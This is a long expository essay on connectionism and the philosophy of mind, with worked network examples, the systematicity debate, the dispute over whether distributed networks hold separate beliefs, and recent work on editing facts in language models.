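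McClelland and a senior colleague, David Rumelhart, came to think that separate stages could not explain how people interpret what they see and hear. Readers use letters to identify a word, but they also use the word to identify its letters. Someone who hears "bat" at a baseball game thinks of the wooden kind because of the setting. A program that settles one part of an interpretation before starting on the next cannot easily let the later parts influence the earlier ones. Rumelhart spent several years trying to capture this influence in conventional programs before giving up.

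The alternative appeared in 1986 in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes of network models by Rumelhart, McClelland and a research group that included Geoffrey Hinton. They proposed that networks of many units working at the same time, with distributed representations and learned weights, could explain abilities as different as memory, speech recognition and spatial reasoning. In the same year Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version of backpropagation that made it practical to train networks with hidden units, which lie between the input and the output.

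Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind* (1989), illustrates parallel processing with a network that interprets the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see facing either of two ways, but not both at once. The network has 16 units, eight for each way of seeing the cube. Each unit stands for a hypothesis about one corner, for instance that the lower-left corner belongs to the front face. Each unit has positive connections to three units whose hypotheses support its own and negative connections to two whose hypotheses contradict it. Rumelhart chose the connection weights so that two contradicting units exactly cancel three supporting ones, for example 1 for each positive connection and −1.5 for each negative one. The drawing also gives every unit a slight push towards becoming active.

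All the units start switched off, and a simulation updates them one at a time in random order. A unit with three active excitatory inputs and one active inhibitory input receives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and switches on. A unit with one active excitatory input and two active inhibitory inputs receives 1 − 3 = −2 and switches off. Units that switch on early help switch on the units they excite and keep off the units they inhibit, and the network nearly always ends with all eight units for one view on and the other eight off. It reaches an interpretation of the whole cube, although each unit only adds up its own inputs and no instruction compares the two views.

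The physicist John Hopfield had shown in 1982 that networks of this kind move towards states with a higher value of a single quantity, which Rumelhart calls goodness of fit:

*G* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + Σ *input*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

The first sum covers pairs of units. When both units in a pair are active, a positive weight between them raises *G* and a negative weight lowers it. The second sum rises as the units agree more closely with the drawing. One can therefore explain what the network does by showing that it has settled in a state that satisfies its constraints better than any neighbouring state does. This differs from explaining a result by listing the instructions that produced it.

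### The brain metaphor

Rumelhart recalls that a sceptical student once asked whether psychologists' theories would be different if computers had been parallel instead of serial. He conceded that they might be, and added that people had always borrowed from the technology of their day. Aristotle compared memory to a wax tablet, and Freud described the libido as if it were a fluid in a hydraulic system. By 1989 Rumelhart was describing the aim of connectionism as "to replace the computer metaphor with the brain metaphor".

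Rumelhart argued against the assumption that a psychologist can study the mind's program and ignore the machine. He said this works for computers only because they are all essentially alike. It makes no difference whether a program runs on an IBM or an Apple, since both have the same general design. A machine with a very different design makes different algorithms easy to implement, so what we know about the brain should affect our guesses about the algorithms it uses.

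Rumelhart's main example was speed. Neurons work in milliseconds and computer components in nanoseconds, about a million times faster. People take about a second to understand a sentence or retrieve a memory, which leaves time for only a hundred or so neural steps in a row. A program that needs thousands of consecutive steps could not finish in that time on such slow parts, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel.

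In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that one can infer little about the number of steps in a mental process from the speed of neurons without also knowing how neurons carry out each step. Symbolic programs can also run in parallel. They also warned against expecting a system to have the same structure at every level, a mistake the Roman poet Lucretius made when he supposed that hooks and eyes hold atoms together. A digital computer's circuits are a network of logic gates, but the computer still processes symbols one step at a time. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since slow neurons are evidence against the long serial programs many psychologists had been writing, but not against symbolic processing.

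Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed both metaphors because they claimed that the mind is literally a classical computer, meaning a machine that builds complex symbols out of simpler ones and processes them according to their structure. Rumelhart rejected the idea of a store of instructions or facts that a separate processor looks up. In a network, the knowledge is part of the processor. He did not reject computation, however, and the same chapter describes backpropagation as a way for a parallel computer to program itself from examples.

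### Four animals on four units

A network with four input units and one output unit is enough to show what it means to store several items in the same connections. Each animal is a pattern of +1 and −1 activations across all four input units. A positive output means that the animal flies, and a negative output means that it does not.

The network learns by a rule based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 suggestion that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change in a weight is the product of the two activations and a learning rate, here 0.25. During training the output unit is held at +1 for animals that fly and −1 for those that don't. The weights start at zero, and the robin, the duck, the trout and the adder are each presented once. The weight from unit 1 changes by −0.25 for the robin and by +0.25 for each of the others,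 so it ends at 0.5, as do the other three weights.

| Animal | Units 1 to 4 | Output | Output without unit 4 | Output without units 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | −1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Duck | +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trout | −1, −1, +1, −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Adder | −1, −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Swallow (new) | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The robin's output is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct, and the outputs for the other three animals are also correct. No single weight stores the fact that robins fly, because all four animals contribute to every weight. Each unit pushes the output in the wrong direction for one animal, as unit 1 does for the robin, but the other three units outweigh it.

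The network was not trained on the swallow, but it classifies it correctly and gives it a stronger output than any of the animals it was trained on. The swallow's pattern differs from the robin's by only one unit and from the duck's by only one, and it has no misleading unit. Rumelhart lists a similar effect among the advantages of network memories, which respond strongly to the typical member of a group even if they have never stored it. The network can generalize without anyone writing a rule for it because similar patterns have similar effects.

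Damage impairs the network gradually. Without unit 4, all five animals remain on the correct side of zero, though most are closer to it. Without units 3 and 4, half the inputs, the network no longer classifies the robin or the duck either way, but it still classifies the other three correctly. In a large network, each unit matters much less than it does here.

A conventional program could store the same facts as four entries at separate addresses. Erasing the entry for the robin would remove that fact completely and leave the others intact. The program would have no entry for the swallow, and could not answer a question about it unless somebody had also written a rule about birds. But separate addresses make exceptions easier to record, because the program can add an entry for the fact that penguins do not fly without changing anything else.

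A penguin with the pattern +1, +1, −1, +1 produces an output of 1, so the network wrongly classifies it as a flying animal. One more round of Hebb's rule, with the output unit held at −1, changes the weights to 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The penguin's output falls to 0, closer to the target of −1, and the outputs for the robin and the duck stay at 1. But the trout's output rises from −1 to 0, so training on the penguin has erased what the network had stored about the trout. Further training cannot fix this, because the penguin and trout patterns are exact opposites, so their outputs must also be opposites and cannot both be negative.

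A hidden unit solves the problem if its incoming weights are 1, 1, −1 and 1 and it becomes active only when its total input is above 3. The total is 4 for the penguin, 2 for the swallow, and 0 or less for the others. If the hidden unit has a weight of −2 to the output and the original weights stay at 0.5, the penguin's output becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and no other output changes. Rumelhart also uses a hidden unit to compute "exclusive or". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks without hidden units cannot compute this function. Backpropagation was important because it could find such weights without anyone designing them.

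This hidden unit works almost like a separate address for penguins, but training usually spreads information across many units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk learned to distinguish consonants from vowels by two patterns across all its hidden units, rather than by one unit for each category. Some philosophers have since argued that a network whose storage is so thoroughly shared cannot contain separate beliefs.

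Fodor and Pylyshyn did not accept resistance to damage as an argument for neural networks. Spreading an item over many units protects it only if the units are in different places in the brain, and a conventional memory can also scatter each symbol over a wide physical area. They concluded that resistance to damage is a property of the hardware. This answers the point about damage but not the point about the swallow, because generalization comes from the overlap between patterns, wherever the units are.

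### Rules as approximations

"Birds fly" describes fairly well what the four-unit network does before the hidden unit is added, although the rule is not stored anywhere in the network. After the network loses units 3 and 4, the rule no longer describes the output for the robin, but the weights and activations still determine that output exactly. Smolensky thought much of human thought is like this.

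The best-known evidence at the time came from Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. After about 200 rounds of training on 460 verbs, most of them regular, it could form the past tense of all of them and of many new verbs. For a time during training it produced forms such as "broked", as young children do. It behaved as if it had discovered the rule "add -ed" and applied it too widely, but training had only adjusted its weights. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network did badly on some new regular verbs, which should be easy for anyone who has the rule.

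Smolensky distinguished three levels of description. The conceptual level covers everyday concepts such as *coffee* and *bird*, and symbolic programs belong at this level. The neural level covers real nerve cells. Between them is the subconceptual level of units and weights, where a unit usually stands for something finer-grained than an everyday concept.

Smolensky compared the relation between symbolic rules and neural networks to that between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe the flight of a ball extremely well but the behaviour of an electron in an atom badly. Quantum mechanics covers both, and explains why Newton's laws work so well for balls. Smolensky similarly expected symbolic rules to be a good approximation when people consciously follow rules, but only a rough one when they rely on intuition. He denied that rules and networks are related like a program's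 source code and its compiled machine instructions, which both describe exactly what the computer does.

On this view even the symbols are approximate. Smolensky suggested finding a network's pattern for coffee by comparing its pattern for "can with coffee" with its pattern for "can without coffee". Starting instead from "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee" would give similar but somewhat different patterns, so no single pattern would always mean *coffee*.

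Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference about speed. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings are merely similar, someone has to explain what kind of similarity is enough. It is not enough that both relations are transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and the inference fails if one premise uses it instead of "slower than". This is a serious demand. Physicists can show in detail when and why Newton's laws hold approximately, but Smolensky had no comparably general account of when networks approximate rules, and he wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks were powerful enough for high-level thought.

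### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument concerned the structure of thoughts. Later writers usually put it as a dilemma, as *Systematicity redux* does. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A theory of the mind should explain why these abilities go together, and not merely allow them to.
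3. Structured symbols explain it. Both thoughts consist of the same parts, so a mind that has the parts and a way of combining them can have either thought.
4. If a network has no structured symbols, nothing in its design connects the two abilities, and it fails to explain systematicity.
5. If a network does have structured symbols, it implements a symbol system. It may then be a good theory of the mind's hardware, but it is not a rival theory of the mind.

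They supported the first step by comparing a speaker with a tourist who has memorized a phrase book. The tourist might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that most animals don't either. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

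A network needs a way to record who loves whom. One proposal was to use features such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved". This fails once there are two relations. The thoughts "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would both activate features for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as objects, and loving and hating, so the network could not tell them apart. A separate feature for each combination would avoid the confusion, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

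Fodor and Pylyshyn listed four options for connectionists. They could continue to do without structured representations, combine structured representations with processing by association, present their networks as implementations of symbol systems, or limit their claims to the parts of thought that consist of statistical inference. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the whole argument rested on the false assumption that structure divided the two sides, since connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks.

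### Binding by multiplication

The best known of these attempts is Smolensky's tensor product, published in 1990. It represents a thought by attaching fillers, such as John and Mary, to roles, such as the lover and the loved. Fillers and roles are both patterns of activation. Multiplying every number in a filler's pattern by every number in a role's pattern attaches the two and gives a grid of numbers.

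Let John be (2, 1) and Mary be (1, 3), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). A third role would hold the verb, but two are enough to show the method.

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1, 3 | −1, −3 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 3, 4 | 1, −2 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 3, 4 | −1, 2 |

Each column has an upper and a lower unit. The four units hold 3, 4, 1 and −2 for the thought that John loves Mary, and 3, 4, −1 and 2 for the thought that Mary loves John, so the same units can represent both thoughts with different values.

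To find the lover, one multiplies each column by the matching number in the lover's pattern, adds the columns and divides by 2 (the sum of the squares of the role's two numbers). For the first thought this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John. Using the pattern for the loved gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is Mary. The method would also work for Bill and Sally, so anything that can fill one role can fill the other.

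Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such recoverable parts explain nothing. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", and a machine can respond to that word. In the grid, John's pattern is not present as a separate item. The upper-left unit has an activation of 3 because John contributes 2 and Mary contributes 1. A mathematician can work out John's contribution, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that only what is present can cause anything.

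That conclusion is too strong. Suppose another layer copies the grid through weights of 1 for the left column and −1 for the right. The activations 3, 4, 1 and −2 become 3, 4, −1 and 2, which changes "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same weights would reverse any other pair. This operation depends on the structure of the thought, and it works even though John's own pattern is never active. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in 1990 about networks that process encoded sentences correctly without first extracting their parts.

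Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that connectionism does not guarantee systematicity. A modeller can train a network to be systematic, but can also train one to recognize "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". If people are systematic as a matter of natural law, a theory that allows both kinds of network has not explained why. Chalmers replied in 1993 that this argument would count against every neural network, including the brain and any network that implements a symbol system. Other critics, including Kenneth Aizawa, pointed out that a programmer can also write a symbolic program that accepts one sentence and rejects the other. To explain systematicity, both sides therefore need a further assumption about how the system acquired its rules or weights.

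Whether the tensor product is "mere implementation" depends on how strictly one defines a symbol system. The example works perfectly because the two role patterns are at right angles. If the loved had the pattern (1, 0) instead, retrieving the lover in the same way would return (2.5, 2.5), which is John plus half of Mary. Symbols stored at separate addresses do not blend like this. Clean symbolic structure is a special case in Smolensky's scheme, as the comparison with quantum mechanics suggests.

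### What networks can do, and why

The dispute then became partly experimental. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed standards for judging networks. A network can recognize "Mary loves John" as a new sequence of words relatively easily. The task is harder if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training, and harder still if the network must also get the meaning right. Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder claimed success on the harder grammatical test in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), but Hadley considered their result a borderline case at best.

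In 2018, João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake tested neural networks on a miniature language of commands, in which "jump around left" meant jumping to the left four times. The networks correctly carried out "jump around right", although that phrase had not occurred in training. But they did very badly on commands longer or shorter than those they had been trained on, which suggested that they were not building the meaning of a command from the meanings of its parts.

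Lake and Baroni obtained a much better result in 2023, which Millière describes in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (2024). They trained a standard transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a long series of artificial tasks, each with its own small grammar for turning instructions into sequences of outputs. For example, a learner might see that one made-up word means a red circle and that adding a second word means three red circles. Given a new word for a blue circle, the learner should be able to work out that adding the second word means three blue circles. The network had no built-in rules for combining words, but after training it handled new grammars from a few examples about as accurately as people did, and made similar mistakes.

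Current language models interpret and write sentences far more complicated than any of these commands, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that neural networks cannot behave systematically. That claim was the most popular support for one half of the dilemma. But Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why a system is systematic, and a high score does not explain why. Training might have built a symbol system in the weights, or something else that usually gives the same results. Lake and Baroni's network became systematic because its training rewarded combining parts in task after task, so its history is part of the explanation, along with its architecture. The same may be true of people, whose history includes both childhood and evolution.

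In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who defend the language of thought, took up the other half of the dilemma, arguing that if deep networks match human performance, they must do so by implementing the core features of a language of thought. McGrath and Russin, among others, dispute whether this would make the networks "mere" implementations.

Millière thinks evidence from inside trained networks points the other way. Researchers have found mechanisms there that attach fillers to roles, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind needs. But the attachment is "fuzzy". A network may hold a role and its filler in overlapping parts of its activation space, so how it treats the role depends partly on the filler. A classical computer, by contrast, treats a variable the same way whatever its value.

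Millière argues that either such partial separation counts as a language of thought, in which case the hypothesis no longer explains much about how the mind works, or it does not, and the networks are doing something other than implementing one. Human reasoning also depends partly on content. Both people and language models do better on a logic problem when its subject is familiar and its conclusion plausible. This similarity suggests, but does not show, that they reason by the same mechanism, and Millière leaves that question open.

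### McClelland and Suri's *The Emergent Mind*

McClelland still defends a strong form of the network analogy. In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), he and Suri, a computational neuroscientist, present the mind as arising from the interaction of very many neurons, much as an ant colony can behave intelligently although individual ants do not. McClelland told the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute that "no one neuron ever really makes a difference".

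Most people would accept that a child can tell a poodle from a dachshund without explicit rules. McClelland makes the more surprising claim that the knowledge behind what people say about poodles doesn't depend on such rules either. In his account, a child learns to anticipate the next words from earlier words and from what is in view. If language has rules, they are latent in these sequences, and a person learns them by adjusting a great many connections. This closely resembles how engineers train language models, as McClelland points out.

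But McClelland does not think that current language models are adequate models of the mind. Human thoughts seem to be "a bit more structured", though McClelland regards this as a difference of degree. When people understand a sentence about making a peanut butter sandwich, its parts support one another and the whole stays in mind, so that they can almost repeat it. The same sentence in an unknown language leaves hardly a trace. McClelland attributes this coherence to influences that run in both directions between parts of the brain, like those in the early models of letters and words. In most current AI systems, activity passes through the layers in one direction only. (A language model's output does become part of its next input, but this returns only the chosen words.)

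Today's models also learn from far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime, about 100,000 times as much by McClelland's estimate. Brains must therefore change their connections much more efficiently, and McClelland says nobody yet knows how.

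## Whether a distributed network can hold separate beliefs, 1990 to 2026

The network that sorted four animals into fliers and non-fliers stored everything it had learned in the same four weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works similarly, people may have no beliefs at all. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe, want, hope and fear. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily understand them, do not exist.

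### Alice, Clouseau and the car keys

Ramsey and colleagues argue that everyday explanation depends on what they call propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs are separate, meaningful states that can each cause, or fail to cause, a given action or further belief. We treat beliefs as separate when we describe someone as losing just one. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needs to know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief, but given that background, he can gain or lose it by itself. We treat beliefs as meaningful when we predict their effects from their content. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train usually conclude that the train will be late when they learn that there is snow there.

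The causal part of the assumption matters most to the argument. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. She goes to the office. Either pair of belief and desire, or both together, could have caused her to go, but on the ordinary view there is a fact about which did. Perhaps she went only to see the assistant. In that case she did want to send e-mail, but that desire did not cause her to go, although it might have if she had not wanted to see him.

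In the Inspector Clouseau example, the butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both. Again we assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used, even if nobody can find it out.

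Most psychological models of memory before connectionism fitted this assumption easily. One example is the "semantic network" of the 1970s, which is a diagram of facts and not a trained neural network. Each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts in it. A modeller can delete one proposition's node without changing the others, and can check which nodes became active when the model answered a question.

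### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they called Network A, to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish. It had 16 input units (eight encoding the animal and eight encoding the property), four hidden units and one output unit.

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
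| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

The code for "fur" is the codes for "fins" and "gills" laid over each other, so no single input unit stands for fur. Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, the learned numbers that each hidden or output unit adds to its total. The network also judged some untrained propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

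Network A stores the information that dogs have fur. But many of its weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer it gives, and each helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "makes no sense" to ask whether the proposition that dogs have fur helped to produce a particular answer. If Clouseau's memory were like this, it would make no sense to ask whether he relied on his belief about the hotel.

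They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and no single difference represents the belief that fish have eggs.

Fodor suggested a further argument to them. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions. But one could train any number of networks to store that proposition, each on a slightly different list, and find no shared feature that a connectionist could describe in terms of weights and units.

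Fodor is an odd source for this last argument. He had pointed out in his own 1974 paper that shells, banknotes and cheques have no physical property in common either, and he did not conclude that money is unreal. Ramsey and colleagues can answer that physics and economics describe different levels, whereas the networks they discussed were offered as psychological theories, in direct competition with theories that mention beliefs. The argument does not apply to a network offered only as an account of how the brain implements beliefs.

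### A conditional claim

Even a very bad theory can be about something real. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus's theory still included planets. Chemists and physicists did give up phlogiston and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, because nothing in the new theories was similar enough to count as the same thing. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding between the two kinds of case is "a judgment call". They think that if memory turned out to resemble Network A, we should conclude that beliefs, like caloric, do not exist, because nothing in the network could plausibly be identified with a belief.

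In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues argued that if the best theory of human memory is a certain kind of network, then beliefs do not exist. Such a network must spread its information widely, have hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and describe cognition itself. They did not claim that beliefs do not exist, and they thought it was too early to tell whether such theories would succeed. They noted that a reader who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can use the same argument to reject the networks, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument for that reason.

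The thesis is a conditional, which protects it from complaints that Network A is a toy. Critics said that the network could not grow to hold hundreds of thousands of propositions, and that a network would need extensive retraining to learn what a person can learn from a single remark, such as where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they win "by default" if such networks are bad models of memory, because a conditional with a false first half is true. That is correct, but a conditional that is true for this reason gives us no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

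Ramsey and colleagues also made a concession that has since become more important. A word processor may scatter parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody can see where the sentence is, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. A trained network might have a similar hidden scheme. They had no proof that it doesn't, and they agreed that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left the search to their critics.

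### Patterns, dispositions and a forgotten robin

Several critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation across a network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and a different proposition produces a different pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

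Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested instead that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even while dry. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues argued that all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so one cannot say that the disposition about the hotel was active while the one about the train was not.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, pointed out that this depends on assuming that if the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored in them is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. The four-animal network from the previous section is simpler than a network with hidden units, but it is enough to show how the assumption can fail.

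The network's four weights were all 0.5. Training on the robin had contributed −0.25 to the first weight and 0.25 to each of the others. Subtracting this contribution leaves 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Animal | Output before | Output after subtracting the robin |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0 |
| Duck | 1 | 1 |
| Trout | −1 | −1 |
| Adder | −1 | −1 |
| Swallow (never trained) | 2 | 1.5 |

Every weight has changed, but of the four trained animals, the network has lost only the robin. We can also calculate how much each memory contributes to an output. The robin's share of the weights adds nothing to the output for the duck (−0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0), although all four weights are in use. For the swallow, the output is 2, and the robin, the duck, the trout and the adder contribute 0.5 each. So the same stored item can be active in one episode and inactive in another, even though it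 has no weights of its own.

This refutes the general assumption, but the example is unusually tidy. It works because the four patterns do not overlap, meaning that multiplying any two of them unit by unit and adding up the results gives zero. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share half their input, and the hidden units do not simply add up their inputs, so the contributions cannot be separated by subtraction. A deeper difficulty is that training the network twice on the swallow alone would also have produced four weights of 0.5. That network would classify the robin correctly without having been trained on it. Whether the weights contain a memory of the robin therefore depends on the network's history, and someone who saw only the four weights could not tell.

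The two histories do share a disposition that can be described in terms of weights. Any network of this simple type will output that robins fly if the last three weights add up to more than the first. In 1995 Smolensky defended beliefs along these lines, arguing that networks that store the same proposition can share a describable property. The corresponding property is much harder to state for a network with hidden units.

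### Clark's test and Stich's objection

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without looking for separate parts of the network. A belief caused an action if the person would not have performed the action without it. For example, a person who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing that there had been a crash. The person would still have called without believing that cats have fur, so that belief was not a cause.

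In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich replied that Clark's test fails when either of two beliefs could lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause of the inference, although it was one.

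The swallow is a case of this kind. Subtracting the robin leaves an output of 1.5, so the network still classifies the swallow as a flier, even though the robin contributed a quarter of the original output. Stich's objection is sound, but it concerns a well-known weakness in defining causes by what would have happened otherwise, and it applies to conventional programs too. If either of two rules in a program would have produced the same result, deleting the one that ran may change nothing. The advantage of a conventional program is that one can look up which rule ran. A network sometimes allows an equivalent check, as with the swallow, because one can measure contributions instead of only testing whether the final answer changes.

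### How much does folk psychology assume?

Other philosophers denied that everyday talk about beliefs makes any claim about the layout of the mind. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts something like propositional modularity and agrees that people think of beliefs as internal causes. But Egan rejects the inference that if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. A representation spread over many units may still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it cannot.

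Egan goes further, arguing that a belief could be a cause even if the particular weights that realize it appeared in no connectionist law. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. Their claim can be true even if the chemical structure that realizes the gene is of no special interest to biochemists and has no separate role in biochemistry. The gene is separate as genetics describes it, and beliefs may likewise be separate as folk psychology describes them, whatever realizes them.

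Egan supports this "minimalist" reading with evidence about who uses folk psychology. Children are competent at it by about six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have views on whether a belief occupies its own part of the mind. They need only assume that beliefs are meaningful inner states that cause behaviour. Folk psychology would still be false if Martians were moving our limbs and mouths by remote control, because our behaviour would not come from beliefs of our own. But discovering that memory is distributed would not falsify the theory in this way.

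This seems the best reply to the 1990 argument as it stands, but it does not fully answer the Clouseau example. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, something must make that true. Egan shows that it need not be a separate structure, but if nothing in Clouseau's head would differ between relying on one belief and relying on the other, the question of which he relied on would have no answer. So minimalism replaces the search for a separate part with a search for a difference in what happens in the head.

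Egan also argues that beliefs do not really come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, similarly holds that everyday beliefs are separate only to a degree, because each depends partly on others. Defenders of the conventional picture, too, have to treat many beliefs as dispositions, because a computer has too few data structures to hold every standing belief as an explicit sentence. Egan notes that they have not explained how a dispositional belief comes to take part in a mental process.

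In *Dealing in Futures*, a paper on the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, Clark took the more radical position that saying people believe something describes a wide range of things they can do. Many specialized networks may together produce these abilities, in ways nobody would guess from the word "belief". Brain injuries give this view some support, since they can remove surprisingly narrow abilities. On this view, a belief may belong only to the whole organism in its surroundings, so failing to find it in a part of the brain doesn't show that the person lacks it.

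The drawback is that beliefs no longer look much like causes. Stich (1994) reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a later review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, that Clark accepted this and denied that folk psychology needs beliefs to be "straightforwardly causally potent". To exclude robots that merely behave as if they had beliefs, Clark added that a believer must be able to recognize its own past mistakes in using a concept and must sometimes be conscious. Stich answered that his cat probably fails the first condition, but many people in his family would insist that it has beliefs. His more serious complaint was that philosophers on all sides, himself included, had made claims about what ordinary people think without doing any experiments to check.

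Stich had by then lost confidence in the conclusion of the 1990 paper for a different reason. If folk psychology is badly wrong, the word "belief" might refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", or to something we had misdescribed, like "planet". In *Do True Believers Exist?* he argued that our intuitions about reference give no definite answer in such cases, so eliminativism may be neither true nor false. Philosophers still disagree about what eliminativism says. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues, against Ramsey's recent account, that it was always mainly a view about how science should revise or retire psychological concepts, and only secondarily about what exists.

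### Editing one fact in a language model

Ramsey and colleagues said it was up to their critics to look for separate propositions in a trained network. Since 2022, researchers have often looked for them in language models, usually for practical reasons. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this research with the older debate. He places passing judgements in a network's activations and standing beliefs in its weights. On his account, the two proposals that Ramsey and colleagues rejected separately describe different things.

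In the best-known experiment on the weights, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) changed where the language model GPT-J placed the Eiffel Tower. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model originally continued with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for the tower's name, which removed that answer, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought it back. Apart from the final step before the output, restoring a middle layer had the largest effect. They then altered weights in such a layer until the model continued with "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, although nobody had trained it to do so.

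This edit looks like a change to one belief that carries through to its consequences, but Chalmers also reports that the change was fragile. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seemed to be tied to words more than to concepts, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

An edit has to meet two competing requirements. It should leave unrelated beliefs alone, as when Henry forgets only about the keys, and it should change whatever follows from the new fact, as in Egan's example of the unplugged phone. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested the second requirement in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). For instance, an edit that gives someone a new father should also give that person new siblings. The editing methods they tried often failed to make these further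 changes. Stating the new fact in the model's input worked better.

In the same year, Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where restoring activations had the largest effect was not reliably the best layer to edit. Altering weights some distance from where a fact about the Eiffel Tower seemed to be stored can still change what a model says about it, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the editor has found the belief.

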